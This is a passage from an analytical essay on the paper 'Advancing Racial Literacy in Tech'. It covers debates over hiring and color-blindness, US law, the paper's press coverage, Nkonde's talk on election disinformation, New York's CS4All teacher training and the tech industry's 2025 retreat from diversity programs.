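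Company records could help considerably in determining whether ignorance or incentives are the main obstacle. A researcher could collect cases in which an employee pointed out a racial harm, estimate how much money and time each fix would have taken, and see which fixes the company made. If ignorance is the main obstacle, most companies should fix a problem once they understand it, even if that takes some money or time. If incentives are the main obstacle, companies should make only the fixes that take little of either. Gebru's story fits the second pattern, but it's one case told by one side, and it doesn't show how many problems Google fixed quietly.

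### Would hiring do more?

A company could skip the training and hire more people who already know about racism from experience. The best argument for this is that they notice racial bias without being trained to. Sweeney began her study after an arrest ad appeared beside her own name. Gebru investigated bias in face recognition software as a researcher at Microsoft, and she pointed out the field's lack of diversity two years before she co-founded the organization Black in AI.

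Companies also seem to hire fewer Black and Latino people than they could. Mason and Kuttal (2024), in *Diversity's Double-Edged Sword*, cite figures showing that Black and Latino people make up 20 percent of computer science graduates but 6 percent of professionals in the software industry. This comparison is better than the one with all science and engineering graduates, but it still doesn't distinguish people who were rejected from those who quit or never applied. It also compares recent graduates with a workforce that includes people who graduated decades ago.

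The paper's own evidence for diverse hiring is financial. Daniels and colleagues describe a "well-measured 'diversity dividend'" for tech development teams and cite two articles in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine. But if diversity and profits are correlated, either could cause the other, since a profitable company can afford to recruit more widely and to keep the people it hires. Even a perfect experiment on profits wouldn't show whether diverse hiring reduces harm to communities of color, which is the paper's concern, because a diverse team could profit from a product that harms those communities.

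Mason and Kuttal studied software development more directly. They paired 24 experienced Black and white developers for a programming task, some with a partner of the same race and some not. The mixed pairs scored higher on productivity and shared decisions well, but they wrote code of the same quality and had more communication problems, discomfort and anxiety. Twelve pairs are too few to settle much. Still, the discomfort supports the argument of "Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech", because a company that hires without teaching people to work together may lose the people it hired.

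The incentives problem also applies to hiring. The Moroccan colleague at Google was a successful hire by most standards, but no one acted on what he knew. To compare hiring with training, researchers could give the same flawed product to teams that differed in racial makeup, training or both, and count how many caught the flaw. They would also have to give some teams authority to stop the release, since a team that can only advise might catch the flaw without affecting the release.

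### Should builders take account of race?

All of these proposals assume that people who build technology should think about race, which supporters of color-blindness dispute. Their strongest argument is that people should be judged as individuals. A loan decision, for example, should depend on the applicant's own finances, and racial categories are crude because they group together people with very different lives. Supporters also argue that if engineers may adjust a system by race for good reasons, others can do it for bad ones, and that an applicant who loses out through an adjustment probably did nothing to cause the original injustice.

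US law has moved toward this position. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected admissions programs that considered applicants' race, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that Louisiana's congressional map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Hendrix describes the decision as further weakening the Voting Rights Act.

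Neither case was about software, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts how developers can correct a biased hiring test. It forbids employers to adjust scores, or use different passing scores, on the basis of race, so a developer can't give Black applicants a lower passing score.

Title VII also restricts unintended discrimination, which lawyers call disparate impact, unless the employer has a sufficient business reason for the practice. Sweeney's 80 percent rule is a rough test for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants could still sue.

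A second order, in July 2025, required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Its list of objectionable concepts included systemic racism, unconscious bias and intersectionality. Systemic racism and intersectionality are close to the core of what Daniels, Nkonde and Mir want engineers to learn. A company that applied their method to a chatbot might have had trouble selling that chatbot to the government.

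Critics of color-blindness reply that software can sort people by race without using race as an input, as the invented lender's software did with postal areas. A supporter could answer that the lender should stop using postal areas, which doesn't require treating any applicant differently by race. That would be a reasonable fix, but the lender needs data on race to find the problem. Federal credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, so a lender may have to guess it from surnames and addresses.

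The two sides disagree less about testing software for racial bias than about using race in decisions. A company can measure how its software treats racial groups and still keep race out of each decision. Outside researchers can measure this too. In May 2026, Stanford HAI reported on the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use and warned in its headline that the algorithms can produce racial bias.

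The legal risk comes when a company acts on what it finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Testing a product before anyone's job or loan depends on it looks safer, since the company would not be taking away a result that an applicant had already earned.

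Daniels and colleagues want people who build technology to address race deliberately, but they don't specify whether a company should collect data on race, use it in testing or let it affect decisions.

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement. Developers could build the same lending software with and without racial testing, then compare the racial gaps in approval, the number of defaults and the cost to applicants of every race. If testing narrowed the gaps without adding many defaults or much cost to applicants, the practical case for ignoring race would be weak. The comparison wouldn't settle whether classifying people by race is wrong in principle, and some supporters of color-blindness would oppose testing even if it worked.

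## How the paper was received and what became of its plans

Daniels and colleagues gave companies few instructions they could follow immediately. They asked leaders to take criticism seriously, state their values, and adapt products to other cultures before launching them abroad rather than after customers complain. Most of their recommendations were next steps for a project they hoped readers would join: a series of online videos, an assessment tool, a curriculum for computer science classrooms, research, pilot workshops and a meeting in late 2019. The list ended with "Your imagination!" and an invitation to register on a project website.

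The authors don't seem to have published an assessment tool or a video series, and there is no obvious public record of the convening. They may have held workshops or meetings privately. Civic Tech Guide, an online directory of technology projects, still listed the project as "active" in May 2023, but its entry, *Racial Literacy in Tech*, consists of text from the paper and mentions no events or products.

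Several of the steps did have a rough equivalent, though educators in New York City produced half of them.

| Planned step | Closest known result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Online videos | A recorded talk, June 2019 | Daniels |
| Assessment tool | Two self-audits for teachers | Educators in New York |
| Computer science curriculum | A teaching guide, 2025 | Educators in New York |
| Research | Thirty interviews, described briefly in 2020 | The authors' team |
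| Pilot workshops | Summer training for teachers, from 2020 | Educators in New York |
| Convening in late 2019 | A lunchtime event at Harvard, February 2020 | Stevenson, Daniels and Nkonde |

Daniels's talk was part of Data & Society's series presenting its current fellows, so it would probably have taken place even if there had been no plan for videos. In the talk, she warned that technology could create "a high-tech Jim Crow", a reference to the laws that once segregated the American South.

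The closest event to the convening Daniels and colleagues had planned was a talk at Harvard Law School on 4 February 2020. Stevenson, the psychologist, gave it under the same title as the paper, opening the spring lunch series of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. Daniels and Nkonde, who had applied his ideas to technology, joined him for the discussion. But the event lasted an hour and a quarter and was one of the center's regular weekly talks.

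### What the press made of it

VentureBeat gave the paper its most detailed press coverage in the November 2019 article on power in AI ethics. The article presented racial literacy mainly as an answer to the industry's slow progress on diversity, as did a short notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Daniels, Nkonde and Mir care about hiring, but their subtitle lists diversity in hiring among the things that "aren't enough", and their main concern is what products do to people. VentureBeat mentioned that engineers would learn to talk openly about harmful products, but a hurried reader could still have mistaken racial literacy for a way to improve recruitment.

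The article also contained a more serious mistake. VentureBeat wrote that the approach includes implicit association tests, which the authors discuss only to argue that they have not worked. A company that relied on the article could have bought the training the authors wanted to replace.

VentureBeat also quoted Nkonde as saying that companies would have to spell out what they stand for and stop trying to please everyone. In the paper, Daniels and colleagues credit the same sentence to Safiya Noble. Nkonde may have repeated it in her interview, or the reporter may have mixed up the two sources. In the article, the sentence directly follows a remark about the team's interviews with tech workers, so an outside scholar's opinion reads like something the team learned from those interviews. The Berkman Klein Center repeated the quotation under Nkonde's name.

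VentureBeat used the paper in a larger argument about which dangers deserve attention, complaining that Elon Musk and others "lavish attention on hypotheticals" about future AI while governments were already using face recognition, for example to track Uighurs in China. Daniels, Nkonde and Mir don't make this argument or discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Their case for acting on racial harm doesn't depend on whether those risks are real, and a company could work on both.

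The article's best example of people changing a company is the protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it, and months later Google pledged to end its contract in 2019. The protest had nothing to do with racial literacy, and although the authors write that change can start with employees, they don't discuss this kind of organizing. An engineer who finds a racial proxy in a product would probably have a better chance of getting it changed with a few thousand coworkers' signatures than with a well-handled conversation.

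### Facebook's one-week limit

The most detailed public application of the method was in Nkonde's lecture at Notre Dame on 4 September 2020, which Beasley published. Two days earlier, Facebook had announced that it would limit political ads in the week before the November presidential election. Nkonde thought the limit was needed but came too late, and asked what a racially literate response would have been.

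Nkonde's example was a Twitter message telling people to leave the presidential line of their ballot blank, or write in a particular group, and then vote in the local races. She expected the message to help Donald Trump if Black voters followed it. Her team had collected about 106,000 tweets and identified at least 600 accounts that behaved like bots. She said the messages were appearing in swing states such as Michigan and Georgia.

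Some of her evidence was weak. She suspected that one frequently mentioned account was a Russian bot, but it called itself "Reporting live from the Kremlin", a name that a covert Russian operation would have good reason to avoid. To show that the message to leave the presidential line blank had entered mainstream politics, she cited a post by Cori Bush, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Missouri. But Bush had urged nearly the opposite. She told people to vote Trump out and also "vote down ballot", which most naturally means voting in the other races as well.

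Nkonde also said that 70,000 people in Detroit had skipped the presidential race in 2016, and that this had swung Michigan, which Trump won by about 10,000 votes. She gave no source for the Detroit figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how many of those voters had been deceived and how many simply disliked both candidates.

Nkonde's application of the intellectual component is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on that one campaign. In the 1930s the American Communist Party found lawyers for the Scottsboro Boys, nine Black teenagers on trial for rape in Alabama. According to Nkonde, communists then used American racism to argue abroad that the United States was unfit to lead the world. In the 1980s, a disinformation campaign blaming the CIA for AIDS spread widely among Black Americans. She said Robert Mueller's investigation of the 2016 election found that Russian disinformation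 had targeted African Americans more than any other group. Someone at Facebook who knew this history would have had reason to look for such messages months before the election.

For the emotional component, Nkonde compared about 2,000 news articles on QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory, with fifty on race and disinformation. She had been a journalist for fifteen years and blamed the difference on editors' discomfort with race. Her experience makes this plausible, but the counts could also reflect how strange and newsworthy QAnon was. They are also weak evidence about Facebook, whose staff might have understood the problem and still settled on one week.

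The action component involves Facebook's revenue. Facebook's limit applied to ads, but the message Nkonde had shown was an ordinary post from an account with about a hundred followers, so even a longer limit would have missed it. Nkonde preferred a ban on accounts that spread conspiracy theories, which would cover ordinary posts but also cost advertising revenue. She said Facebook was willing to give up that revenue for one week.

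How much Facebook would lose depends on what it removes. Nkonde said that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that posted under false identities, had spent $100,000 in one month of 2016. Facebook could easily afford to lose that revenue. It would lose more by removing popular accounts, especially the most popular ones.

Other sources also point to business incentives. In his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, Ben Green cites reporting that Facebook's leaders resisted strong measures against disinformation and put business strategy first. A racial equity report from the AI Now Institute (2023) lists advertising as one of five parts of the largest tech companies' business model that together worsen racial inequity, including in access to information and democratic participation. If these sources are right, teaching Facebook's managers about the Scottsboro Boys might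 have improved their monitoring, but they would still have had a financial reason to leave popular posts up.

Nkonde seemed to accept this when she took questions. She called disinformation "too big for the individual" and described her work on a bill that treated social media users as consumers with a right to truthful advertising. Asked which companies were doing well, she named IBM, which had stopped selling face recognition to police that summer. Microsoft and Amazon then made similar pledges. She noted that critics had called IBM a minor player in that market, which suggests it had less to lose. She didn't claim that any of the three companies had used her framework.

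### New York's computer science classrooms

The paper has had its clearest influence on teachers. In 2015 New York City promised to provide meaningful computer science teaching to all 1.1 million of its public school students within ten years, through a program called Computer Science for All (CS4All). In *Preface*, which opens a guide for teachers, Hoadley, Kuyenga and Crawford describe how the program came to include training on racism and other forms of inequity. In summer 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, the program gave nearly 100 educators and administrators online workshops on racial literacy, teaching multilingual students, and designing lessons that work for students with disabilities.

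The program has repeated the summer training every year, and teachers can continue through four levels, mentoring colleagues in the last. CS4All reports that over 300 teachers have taken the introductory courses and that almost 20 percent, or about sixty, have made long-term commitments. That is a small number for a school system of this size, but more than any tech company is known to have trained in the paper's method.

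Lloyd Talley, a developmental psychologist whose consultancy helped design the training, is affiliated with the center that Stevenson directs at the University of Pennsylvania. CS4All's web page for teachers, *Racial Literacy in Tech*, quotes the paper's three components and pairs each with one of Stevenson's three steps. It pairs the intellectual component with reading an encounter, the emotional component with recasting it, and the commitment to act with resolving it.

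Stevenson designed his steps for tense encounters, so the pairing only works if they take on a broader meaning. In *Getting Started with Digital Racial Literacy in Computer Science Education*, a chapter of the same guide, Talley widens the reading step to include the history and politics of race, and the resolving step to include action against the causes of racial tension. He calls the paper's definition of racial literacy in technology "foundational" and names his own combination of it with other work "digital racial literacy".

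This deals with a problem the paper left open, since an engineer can cause harm without having a stressful encounter. But handling a tense conversation and finding bias in software are different skills, and Talley offers no evidence that practicing one improves the other.

The lessons in the guide vary in how much they involve computing. Brandie, an elementary school teacher, showed her fifth graders a soap dispenser that worked for a white hand and even for a white paper towel, but not for a Black hand, and let them work out what was wrong. This is close to what Daniels, Nkonde and Mir wanted, because the children learned about a technical failure and its racial effect at the same time.

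The main worked example in Talley's *Applying Digital Racial Literacy in Computer Science Education* is Brandie's unit on *Ghost Boys*, a novel about a Black boy shot by a police officer. She warned parents in advance, used a chart to help students name their feelings, and gave each student a private journal. At the end, students could respond to the book with a coding project, but few had the skills to do one well. The unit sounds like a careful literature lesson, but it would teach a future programmer very little about software.

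The guide also includes the nearest thing to the assessment tool that the authors had planned. In Talley, in *Auditing Your Digital Racial Literacy Practice*, teachers find two audits. One covers their teaching in general and applies Stevenson's three steps to four areas:

- technology
- representation
- access and workforce development
- justice, advocacy and empowerment

Under technology, for example, teachers ask themselves whether they make students aware of algorithmic bias, whether students can express their feelings about it, and whether students understand how it enters a product. The other audit has seven prompts for a single lesson or unit.

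Both audits depend on teachers' judgment of their own work and have no scoring system, so they are better for planning lessons than for checking whether students have learned anything. Jami, another teacher, had seen colleagues try to make existing lessons "fit" the criteria instead of looking for improvements. She also said many students at her mostly Latino school found the lessons irrelevant because most of the content was about Black Americans. Brandie had the opposite difficulty at a mostly white school, where there could be just one Black student in the room during a lesson on racism.

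Nobody seems to have published a test of whether digital racial literacy makes students better at spotting or fixing biased technology. The closest evidence is in *Insights from the CS4All Initiative*, in which Li, Fancsali and colleagues (2025) studied the wider program. They found that culturally responsive teaching, a broader approach that draws on students' backgrounds, was linked to more positive attitudes to computer science, especially among younger students. This doesn't show that the teaching caused the attitudes. After computer science instruction in general, students became slightly more confident, while their enjoyment and sense of belonging fell slightly.

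New York has also not yet kept its promise. According to Chalkbeat's *In the AI era, NYC schools need a computer science reboot* (2026), 20 percent of students were taking computer science in 2024, up from about 5.5 percent in 2016, and only about one school in five met the program's goals for girls, Black students and Latino students. Eli Dvorkin of the Center for an Urban Future, a think tank, told Chalkbeat that work continued but no central effort now coordinated it. He wants every teacher to cover how AI tools work and when to use them. That could bring lessons on racial bias to many more students, though he didn't propose such lessons in the interview.

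The teaching materials should outlast the city's attention. The educators used National Science Foundation money to turn them into the Computer Science Educational Justice Collective's *Advancing Educational Equity in Computer Science* (2025), a free online guide that teachers elsewhere can use and adapt.

### Scholars and companies

Academics outside education seem to have used the paper less. *Discipline, method, and theory at the interface of race and technology* includes it in a reference list, and the Social Science Research Council includes it in an online library on technology and justice. A slide on the blog of City, University of London shows that Nkonde presented the framework in a keynote at ALTc21, a 2021 conference on learning technology. These examples suggest that people knew of the paper, but not that they tested its claims. Published criticism of the paper itself is hard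 to find.

Some researchers made similar proposals, whether or not the paper influenced them. In the special issue that Green edited, Jenny Ungbha Korn called for a technology ethics based on critical race theory, which studies how law and institutions maintain racism. *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023) cites several studies that recommend discussing structural racism with software engineers as one of the main ways to address biased software. These recommendations lend some support to the general idea, but they aren't evidence for the three-part method in *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*.

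No company seems to have announced that it adopted the method. TikTok came closest by putting Nkonde on its content advisory board in 2020, which gave her access to the company but isn't the same as training engineers or changing how they work. Black users were angry that the platform seemed to be suppressing hashtags about Black Lives Matter, and Nkonde said the company wanted someone who understood the social context.

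Google planned training closer to what the authors had in mind. In June 2020, HR Dive reported, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised antiracism courses for employees at all levels, covering systemic racism and "racial consciousness". The announcement did not connect the courses to the paper. Google also set a goal, in *Our commitments to racial equity*, of improving the representation of underrepresented groups in its leadership by 30 percent by 2025.

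### The retreat from diversity programs

Large tech companies then began to withdraw from this kind of work. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, told employees that it was ending its equity and inclusion training and would no longer have a team focused on diversity. It also stopped seeking a diverse set of candidates for each job. Amazon had told its staff a few weeks earlier that it was winding down some diversity programs. In February 2025 Google abandoned its hiring targets for underrepresented groups. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not publish their usual workforce diversity reports that year.

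Not every company did the same. Apple's board opposed a proposal to abolish the company's diversity programs, and shareholders rejected it by a large margin in February 2025.

Meta and Google both cited changes in the law or in federal policy as reasons for cutting their programs. That makes it hard to tell how much their leaders believed in the programs, since a company that did might still cut them to avoid a lawsuit or keep a government contract. But the timing fits the view that companies respond to incentives. They made their promises in 2020, when employees and the public were demanding action on racism, and dropped many of them when they came under pressure to end such programs.

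The retreat from diversity programs makes the paper's proposal harder to carry out, though it doesn't prove Daniels, Nkonde and Mir wrong, since they had argued that such programs were not enough. If Nkonde's account of the interviews is right, a company that closes its diversity team may lose the people most likely to ask for racial literacy training and most able to teach it. Meta also said it would replace its old training with programs on fair practices for everyone, regardless of background, which is the race-neutral language that Daniels and colleagues criticized in 2019.

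The missing workforce reports matter too, because outsiders can check figures like the ones the paper gives for Facebook's staff only if companies publish them. Without new reports, it will be harder for critics to show that a company is hiring fewer Black engineers, or for a company to get credit for hiring more.

Engineers could still pursue the paper's main aim without a diversity office by checking for racial gaps when they test a product for other faults. They could compare error rates without breathing exercises or five stages of awareness, but someone would have to think of making the comparison and persuade the company to act on the result.
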